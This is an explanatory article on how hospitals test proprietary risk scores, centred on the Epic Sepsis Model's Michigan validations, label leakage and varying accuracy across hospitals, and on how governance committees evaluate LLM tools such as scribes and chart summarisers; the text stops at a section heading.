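# Local validation of proprietary clinical prediction models: the Epic Sepsis Model and the approval of LLM tools in hospitals

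## How hospital risk scores and LLM tools work and how they are tested

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's data into a risk score for a defined outcome, such as a heart attack or a severe infection. Many US hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their electronic health record. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), a sepsis risk score from the record company Epic Systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as possibly the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. The ESM is proprietary, and hospitals that use it cannot assume that it will perform as well on their own patients as it did on the vendor's data.

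Local validation means testing a tool on the patients, records and workflow of the institution that will use it. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published such a test of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found that the ESM performed substantially worse than Epic had reported, with an AUROC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Hospitals now also approve tools built on large language models (LLMs), which write text instead of computing a risk. Whether the experience with the ESM applies to LLM tools depends a good deal on how each kind of product works and what the tests can measure.

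### Sepsis and the value of hours

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the immune system reacts so strongly to an infection that it damages the body's own organs. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) lists fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion among the common signs. All of these have many other causes, and no single blood test can confirm or rule out sepsis. According to CDC's *About Sepsis*, at least 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice.

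Doctors treat sepsis mainly with antibiotics and fluids. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antimicrobials ideally within one hour when sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis). For possible sepsis without shock, they allow a rapid investigation first, followed by antimicrobials within three hours if sepsis is still suspected. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both time limits as very low. Randomised trials of antibiotic timing are hard to run, so most of the evidence comes from comparing patients who happened to get antibiotics early with patients who got them late.

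*Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) followed 29,647 adults at 67 Michigan hospitals. It counted antibiotics as timely if they came within three hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure and within five hours for everyone else. After adjustment for illness severity and other characteristics, 30-day mortality was 18.9% with timely antibiotics and 21.0% with delayed ones. Among patients with low blood pressure, the difference was under one percentage point and could have been chance, but the delayed patients in that group typically waited only about four and a half hours for their first dose. A delay of hours therefore probably raises mortality by a couple of percentage points in this population, though late-treated patients may differ in ways that adjustment doesn't capture.

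In the same data, patients who arrived with stomach or bowel symptoms had lower odds of timely antibiotics, presumably because their illness looked like something else. An early warning could help such patients, but it adds little when the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. SCCM recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis. The screening tools it names are simple ones such as NEWS, a score that staff can add up from vital signs, so a proprietary model has to perform better than these to justify its alerts.

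### From the record to an alert

Version 1 of the ESM, which Epic released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, which reduces the risk of fitting quirks in the data. Version 2, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model. It uses a long series of small decision trees, built from questions such as "Is the heart rate above 110?" and "Is the patient over 65?", and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can also tune version 2 to its own past patients (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

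The inputs are already in the patient's record: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. Epic began with 900 candidate variables for version 2 and ended with 66 features, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. When a score crosses a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

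The hospital chooses that threshold. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, but Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. A hospital that copies another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than its staff expect, or overwhelm them with alerts.

### Sensitivity, PPV and the other measures

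Every test of a risk score needs a rule, called the label, for deciding which patients had the outcome and when it began. The right label for sepsis is not obvious. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and got sepsis rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

Once the label and the threshold are fixed, evaluators can count how often the tool's flags match the label. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases. PPV is the closest of these measures to a nurse's experience, because nurses see the alerts but have no way of noticing when the tool correctly leaves a patient unflagged.

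Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, and a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The tool flags 30 of the 50 cases and misses 20. It also flags a tenth of the 950 patients without sepsis, which makes 95 false alerts. Of 125 alerts, 30 are true, so the PPV is 24%. Now install the same tool in a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and suppose that sensitivity and specificity stay exactly as they were. It flags 6 cases and raises 99 false alerts, and the PPV falls to about 6%. Staff at the first hospital see roughly three false alerts for each true one; staff at the second see more than sixteen. In general:

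PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome. Real figures behave the same way. At the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% for ESM v2 at a threshold of 25. With sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalisations, that gave a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts per true one.

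Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so one pair of sensitivity and specificity values describes the tool at only one threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Because it compares one case with one non-case, it does not depend on how common cases are, and the two invented hospitals could have identical AUROCs. The AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing models, but nearly useless for predicting how many false alerts a ward will get.

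Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would make the risks far too low but leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. An ESM v2 score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, as Dutta and colleagues point out, although the 0 to 100 scale looks like a percentage. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a model at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that predicts low blood pressure during dialysis. Its developers set the alert threshold at about 0.36 and then rescaled the display so that clinicians see the threshold as 0.50, which the paper presents as a way to give users a consistent boundary. This design is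 reasonable as long as nobody reads the 0.50 as a 50% risk.

Results can also change substantially depending on whether an analysis counts patients or predictions. A patient-level analysis counts each hospital stay once, usually by its highest score. A prediction-level analysis goes through the stay in steps and checks, at each step, whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. At Tufts, switching from patient-level to prediction-level analysis cut the PPV from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, with the same model and the same patients. Patient-level figures are useful for judging whether the tool ever flagged a patient in time. The burden on staff is better estimated from prediction-level figures, although hospitals often mute repeat alerts, which changes the count again.

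### Kinds of test

The tests use the same measures but differ in whose patients supply the data and whether anyone acts on the output.

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as those used to build it. *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum*, a review of AI in eye care, defines it as holding back part of the data for testing or resampling the data repeatedly. This checks whether the developers found a real pattern or fit noise. External validation tests the model on patients from a place or period that the developers did not use, to check whether the pattern holds for them too.

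Local validation tests whether a tool works at the hospital that will use it. A test at Michigan is an external validation of the model in general and a local validation for Michigan, but not for a hospital in Ohio. Local validation also checks whether the model receives the right data from the hospital's records. Staff at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, had to map ESM v2's inputs to their local equivalents in the record before they could run the model. A mistake in that mapping would not show up in any other hospital's results.

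A local validation can use old records, but these can make a model look better than it would in live use because they may contain results that someone entered or corrected hours after the model would have needed them. A silent trial instead runs the tool on live data while hiding its output from the staff who treat the patients. In a 2024 silent trial at Mass General Brigham, the software scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. A silent trial estimates how well the tool would perform, and how often it would trigger an alert, if the hospital switched it on. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that it lets a hospital select thresholds, test how the tool fits into the workflow and check that running it is feasible. It cannot show how clinicians will respond to alerts. There is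 also no agreed way to run a silent trial; *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines.

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly checking whether a tool still works and whether staff use it as intended after they begin to rely on it. Performance is harder to measure at this stage because the tool now influences the outcome. If an alert leads to prompt antibiotics, the treatment may prevent the organ damage that would have made the alert count as true. Conversely, common sepsis labels require that someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that triggers those orders can help create the case it appears to have predicted.

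### What hospitals use LLMs for

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Hospitals use these models mostly to read and write. In a survey of early adopters for the trade magazine *24×7*, Alyx Arnett (2026) describes a tool at Stanford Medicine Children's Health that reads a patient's message, looks up information in the chart and drafts a reply, which the clinician can edit before sending. Visit scribes listen to the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note. Chart summarisers condense a long record into a summary that a doctor can read before seeing the patient.

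With chat over the record, a clinician types a question about a patient and gets an answer drawn from that patient's chart. The tool needs access to patients' records, which a general hospital chatbot can work without. When Arnett wrote, Boston Children's Hospital had linked its internal chatbot to policies and other documents on its intranet but had not yet launched a connection to patients' records.

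An LLM tool combines a retrieval step, a prompt, a base model and an interface. Suppose a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since starting a new blood-pressure pill and asks whether to stop it. The retrieval step searches her record for what seems relevant, perhaps the medication list and the last clinic note. The prompt, which the vendor or the hospital wrote in advance, contains instructions to draft a short, polite reply and not to change any prescription. The base model takes her message, the retrieved records and the prompt, and generates the draft. Often a company such as OpenAI runs this model, and the hospital reaches it over a network connection. The interface then shows the doctor the draft, with buttons to edit it or start afresh.

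Each layer can fail separately. If retrieval misses last week's kidney test, even an excellent model will write a reply that doesn't take it into account. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich, told Arnett that retrieval "can fail silently" and that a model may still blend the retrieved text with its own prior generalisations. An interface that makes sending easier than editing also makes people more likely to send replies unedited. A published score for the base model is therefore weak evidence of how well the product works, so tests should cover the whole product, using the hospital's own records.

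### Why free text has no threshold

A sepsis score is one number and the label is yes or no, so a computer can compare them for every patient in the hospital. The reply to the dizzy patient can't be checked this way because many different replies would be fine. A bad one might contain an invented fact, leave out the advice to seek urgent care if she faints, or be correct but so cold that she stops writing. These faults differ in kind and severity, and the hospital can't balance them by adjusting a threshold, as it can balance missed cases against false alerts with a sepsis score.

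Some of the measures used for risk scores have rough counterparts for LLM chart summaries. If reviewers list the facts that a summary should contain, the share it omits resembles the share of cases a risk score misses (one minus sensitivity). The share of its statements that the chart does not support resembles the share of alerts that are false (one minus PPV). Specificity has no counterpart, because nobody can count everything a summary was right to leave out. Listing the facts also requires a clinician to judge what mattered for the patient, and two clinicians may well disagree.

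Evaluators therefore need several rates, each tied to a task and each requiring human readers or a substitute. In a study that Busch co-authored, radiologists checked LLM-simplified CT reports for cancer patients and found factual errors in 6% and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. Busch worries more about the omissions. If a summary leaves out a lung nodule, the remaining text is still coherent, and the reader has no cue that anything is missing. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review that matches tools to local measures, likewise proposes measuring fidelity to the source and omitted high-risk information for chart summaries. For scribes, it proposes measuring consequential errors and the total time spent on documentation and review. Including review time is sensible because a note that takes two seconds to generate may take five minutes to correct.

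### What a governance committee decides

A health system's governance committee approves, restricts and withdraws AI tools. Before any pilot, the committee decides what the tool is for, who may use it and what evidence it wants to see. For a purchased LLM tool, it also has reason to ask the vendor about a few points that Busch lists: whether the vendor keeps patient data or trains on it, whether the hospital can keep the model at a fixed version, whether the vendor announces updates, and whether the hospital can test a change or roll it back.

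After a silent trial or a pilot, the committee decides whether to expand, revise or stop. The roadmap in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* calls for the evidence for this decision to be specified in advance, which makes it harder to call any result a success. Approval also covers settings. For a risk score, these include the threshold, the patients it covers and who receives the alert. For an LLM tool, Liu and colleagues recommend that the hospital specify prohibited outputs, the model and prompt versions, when the tool should decline to answer, and whether a clinician must confirm a text before it enters the record. Their own hospital has used an LLM tool to support dialysis rounds since April 2024 without a prospective clinical validation, and they do not claim that every control on their list is in place there.

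The committee makes further decisions when monitoring reveals a problem, when the vendor changes the model, or when staff start using the tool for something the committee never considered. It can then order a new test, narrow the permitted use or switch the tool off. It is hard to say how often committees do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of oversight after deployment, found repeated calls for clear ownership and for rules on retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in routine practice.

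## The Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model

The 2021 study grew out of the work of a committee overseeing the use of machine learning at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Michigan Medicine had asked Karandeep Singh, a physician and informatics researcher there, to chair it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, which cites a report in *Wired*, Singh became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed. Michigan already had a licence for the ESM. Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, but nobody independent of the company had validated it.

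### Alerts and missed cases at a score of 6

Singh, first author Andrew Wong and their colleagues studied the records of 27,697 adults admitted to Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations, all with scores from version 1 of the model. The team counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of body-wide inflammation (such as a fast heart rate) and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

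For each stay, the team used the highest score from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, or from the whole stay if the patient never met them. They left out stays in which the software could have shown alerts to staff. The study therefore counted alerts that the scores would have triggered, which can't have changed anybody's treatment.

The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's internal documents, and results Epic had reported with researchers at other health systems, gave values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) presented the 0.63 as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is a different measure. That share depends on the threshold, and at Michigan's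 threshold it was about 80%. It is also a poor measure of performance, because a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% of stays correctly.

Michigan Medicine's threshold was 6 on the model's scale of 0 to 100. The study reports 6,971 stays with an alert and 1,709 missed cases, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
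| Score reached 6 (alert) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. It did not flag 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%.

The model did better than chance, but not by much. Its alerts covered 18% of all stays, and picking 18% of stays at random would have found about 460 sepsis cases. An alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, while the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%. Fierce Healthcare also lists a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

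A clinician who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's article reported 15, but the published counts yield eight. If the clinician instead re-evaluated patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would be 109.

Anand Habib, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, described his experience of such alerts on a podcast. One of his patients had a lung disease that caused shortness of breath and a rapid heart rate. MedCity News reported that warnings of possible sepsis appeared for this patient two or three times a day. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

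### The 183 patients with late antibiotics

The Michigan team also compared the alerts with what clinicians had done without them. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. An alert had the best chance of helping patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, and the model would have raised one for such patients in 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (7%).

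The 7% is a share of all 2,552 stays with sepsis, including those of patients whom clinicians treated on time. It is easy to misread because the study, as quoted by Fierce Healthcare, states that the model identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis "who were missed by a clinician". A fairer calculation counts only the patients who were treated late. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, so about 680 had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. Adding the 183 patients whom the model flagged but clinicians did not treat on time gives roughly 870 patients with late treatment, and the model flagged 21% of them.

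So the model did better on this group than the 7% suggests. It did better still on patients who needed it less, flagging 660 (39%) of the roughly 1,700 patients with sepsis who received timely antibiotics. Patients treated on time were almost twice as likely to have an alert as those treated late. These counts fit two explanations. Some patients may show few signs of sepsis, so both the doctor and the model miss them, or the score may rise partly because clinicians have started to act.

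It is also unclear how many of the 183 patients an alert would have helped. Late antibiotics don't always mean the doctor missed the sepsis, and staff may ignore an alert, especially when there are 38 alerts for each such patient. But an alert might also have sped up some treatment that the study already counted as timely.

### Label leakage and the second Michigan study

In label leakage, a model gets credit in a test for information that exists only because clinicians have already recognised the outcome. Take an invented patient at a hospital with a threshold of 6:

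| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She arrives with stomach pain and a slight fever | 2 |
| 10:00 | Her heart rate rises | 4 |
| 10:30 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:45 | The model recalculates with the new orders in the record | 9 |
| 11:20 | Laboratory results show organ dysfunction, and she now meets the sepsis criteria | 14 |
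| 15:00 | She is in intensive care | 40 |

If the evaluators count every score until she leaves the hospital, her highest is 40 and they credit the model with finding the case. If they count only scores from before 11:20, when she met the criteria, her highest is 9 and they still credit the model. But the first alert came at 10:45, 15 minutes after the doctor ordered antibiotics. For a hospital hoping for an early warning, the scores that matter are those from before the doctor's first order. The highest of these is 4, which counts as a miss.

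Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made this comparison using 77,582 Michigan Medicine hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They used the same threshold of 6 and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

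| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.62 closely matches the 0.63 of the first study. The 0.47 is slightly worse than a coin toss.

The invented patient was typical. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Half of the antibiotic orders came at least 55 minutes before that point. Kamran and colleagues note that a federal quality measure for sepsis care rewards early treatment, so US clinicians have reason to act before they are sure.

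The 0.47 may understate the model's performance, because an order is an imperfect sign that doctors suspect sepsis. Lactate was the first such order in 47% of the stays with sepsis, but doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons, so excluding every score after a routine lactate test may be too strict. When Kamran and colleagues cut off the scores only at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor.

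The model also had less data early in the stay. At the first sign of treatment, a patient with sepsis typically had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from reliance on clinicians' actions, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before the criteria were met to 0.51 for those made before treatment, while the ESM's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On a rough reading, 0.09 of the ESM's 0.15 drop could come from having earlier and sparser data, and the other 0.06 from its use of orders. Among patients with similar numbers of orders, the ESM still did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, though the gap shrank as the number of orders grew.

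Using each stay's highest score may also be a problem, because patients observed for longer have more opportunities to reach a high score by chance. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. This difference could push the AUROC below 0.5 even for a model with some predictive ability, and it would also lower the AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63. The same problem affected the comparison model, but its AUROC fell less.

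Whether the correct figure is 0.47 or 0.55, version 1 of the model gave Michigan's clinicians very little warning of sepsis before they had started to act on it.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 come from tests that differed in several ways, so the figures alone can't show which difference mattered. The second Michigan study is most useful on timing, because it used one hospital, one set of scores and one label, and changed only which scores counted. That lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.62, a larger difference than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Kamran and colleagues report that institutions with strong results had counted all predictions during a stay. It is less clear which scores Epic counted for its own documents.

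Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way is trained to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and cannot learn from cases that every clinician missed.

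The sepsis label is a second difference. Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, and Singh pointed out that billing varies between hospitals and between services within a hospital. Wong told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned to identify patients whom the hospital would bill for sepsis, who are not the same group as patients who meet the clinical criteria. Both researchers thought this helped explain the gap, and they may well be right, but the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would require scoring the same Michigan stays against both labels, with the timing held fixed.

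The distinction between billing codes and clinical criteria is also not sharp. Michigan's own label counted a patient as having sepsis in either of two ways. One required a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The other used the CDC's criteria, which require a blood culture and antibiotics and so also depend on clinicians' decisions. Singh objected to using billing codes alone.

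Version 1 used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, which could make the score rise after a doctor had already decided to treat. Kamran and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the model's poor performance before antibiotic orders. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, likewise said "we suspect" that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion. The comparison with the order-free model supports this hypothesis. But the AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers used only scores from before the first blood culture, so antibiotic orders may explain only part of the poor performance.

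Version 1 is a weighted sum, so someone with the formula could test this more directly by removing the antibiotic terms, recalculating every score and measuring the change in AUROC. Kamran and colleagues did not do this. Epic later reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. These changes suggest that Epic took both criticisms seriously, but they don't show how much either problem had contributed to the gap.

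Finally, Michigan's patients may have differed from Epic's. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and Michigan Medicine was not among them. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the 2021 study, argued for this explanation on the grounds that a model that succeeds in one place or period may fail in another. Later research across nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, makes it more plausible. Still, the model reached 0.87 on Michigan's patients when every score counted, so differences between patients may have contributed to the 0.63 result but are not needed to explain it.

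The data show that timing alone can produce a gap this large, and the researchers' accounts show that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. It is still a matter of judgement how much of the gap came from billing codes, antibiotic inputs or the mix of patients.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold. According to Epic, a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one would produce fewer false alerts and suit attending physicians and nurses.

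Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have found fewer than 33% of the cases. More importantly, the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

Epic also told Tech Brew, in *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse than reported* (2021), that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation, analysis and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. Version 1's coefficients were static, as Dutta and colleagues note, so a hospital could tune only the threshold and the workflow around the alerts. Epic's point about validation is close to its critics' position. Wong told MedCity News that hospitals should run their own validation studies to decide whether to deploy such models at all. If a hospital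 needs to validate the model before using it, it can't rely on the accuracy figure in the vendor's documents.

Epic's strongest point was that the model exists to find the harder cases of sepsis, since clinicians recognise many patients unaided. Epic read the 183 patients as evidence that the model would have found people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a fair reading of the same number that the researchers used as a criticism. But it omits the 6,971 alerts it took to find those patients, and the much larger group of patients who received antibiotics late and whom the model did not flag.

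The company also told *Contagion*, for *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), that the model can identify patients becoming septic up to four hours earlier than a clinician. The phrase "up to" makes the claim hard to test. Some patients may well have had four hours' warning, but in the second Michigan study the model flagged only one in five patients with sepsis before any sign of treatment.

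Epic also cited favourable research from elsewhere. A preprint from University of Colorado Health had found the model more accurate than the early warning score it was then using, and a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina had associated the model with lower mortality among patients with sepsis. Neither result contradicts Michigan's, because a model can be more accurate than a weaker score and still have a low AUROC, and a hospital can improve its sepsis care while introducing a mediocre alert.

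Despite the critical headlines, Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. On Twitter, he asked people not to "dunk" on the company. He also told Contagion that his group had tested another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, and found it as effective as the company claimed. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Epic's accuracy figures are generally unreliable. Epic may have calculated its figure for the ESM correctly and still have given hospitals the wrong expectation, because hospitals want to know whether a sepsis alert will warn staff in time, and an AUROC based on billing codes and clinicians' own interventions is little help in judging that.

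### What Epic had disclosed, and to whom

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". In its statement to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that administrators could see the full mathematical formula and the model inputs on their own systems. Customers could use UserWeb, Epic's customer website, to read accuracy measurements and information about how the model was trained. According to Jercich, the company called this "complete transparency".

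Both descriptions can be true. Epic had 170 customers using the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, and staff at those customers with the right access could look up how it worked, so version 1 was not a black box to them. An administrator who read the list of inputs could have noticed the antibiotic orders and asked whether the alerts would come too late. But the researchers' complaint was about the documents that reported how well the model performed. Access to the formula doesn't resolve that complaint, because the formula doesn't show how often the score is right or how the vendor decided which patients had sepsis.

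People outside the customer hospitals had far less information. Clinicians writing national sepsis guidelines, for example, could not use UserWeb to check a model that hundreds of hospitals had installed. They had only a few published results, some produced with Epic's participation, and whatever customers chose to repeat. In CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), a customer quoted an Epic report that gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. A customer who had seen these numbers would not have been shocked by Michigan's PPV of 12% at a threshold of 6.

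The same article gives a negative predictive value of 93% at the lower threshold and 97% at the higher one. If a model ranks patients better than chance, this value should fall as the threshold rises, because more high-risk patients go unflagged. Someone may have swapped the two numbers, or they may come from different groups of patients. An outsider can't tell without the original report, its definition of sepsis and its counts.

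Independent reviewers mainly lacked a checkable account of how Epic's test defined sepsis and its onset, which scores it counted, and how the results varied between sites. They also needed scores for real patients, which existed only inside hospitals that ran the model. The Michigan team could do the study because they worked at such a hospital. Even there, Singh told Contagion, it was hard to know how far to trust a confidential information sheet when the developer alone had decided what it contained.

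Habib and colleagues put much of the responsibility on health systems. They wanted health systems to employ data scientists to evaluate such models, much as they already help clinicians adapt national guidelines to local patients. But they doubted this would be enough for more complex machine-learning tools, where the barriers to local validation might be "insurmountable". For those tools, they wanted developers to publish the model's performance, its variables and the settings in which it was tested, or to supply code and data on request. The ESM was easier to validate because it produced one number from a formula that customers could read. Even so, hundreds of hospitals were already using it when the Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

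## Tests of the sepsis model at other hospitals and of its second version

Tests at other hospitals suggest that Michigan Medicine's poor result with version 1 of the ESM was fairly typical, although accuracy varied a great deal between hospitals. Version 2 has done much better, about as well as Epic said it would.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction*, measured the accuracy of version 1 at nine hospitals in the same network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan, whose researchers took part, the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple health conditions and more patients with cancer. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review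 and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team:

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
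| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model scored below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range for version 1, at all nine hospitals. It scored below Michigan's 0.63 at three of them and above it at six, so Michigan's result was below the middle of the group but well inside it. Different definitions of sepsis are unlikely to explain the spread between hospitals, because one team analysed all nine.

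Differences among the patients without sepsis can explain why accuracy was worse where sepsis was more common. The AUROC does not depend on how common cases are, but it does depend on how closely the other patients resemble them. A patient with sepsis is much easier to pick out among people with sprained ankles than on a cancer ward, where many patients have fevers, fast heart rates and abnormal blood counts for other reasons. Dutta and colleagues saw this effect with version 2 at Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters, about two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

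The data from the nine hospitals support this explanation less firmly than the summary suggests. Most of the pattern comes from hospitals A and B, which had by far the highest sepsis rates and the lowest AUROCs. Among the other seven, sepsis rate and AUROC have little relationship. Hospital E, for example, had a higher sepsis rate than hospital H but also a much higher AUROC. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from the effects of cancer or multiple illnesses, because all three tend to go together.

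Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals", where patients are less severely ill. That is plausible for ranking patients by risk. But a lower sepsis rate also tends to lower the PPV, so nurses there may not experience a higher AUROC as an improvement.

### Two emergency departments in Houston

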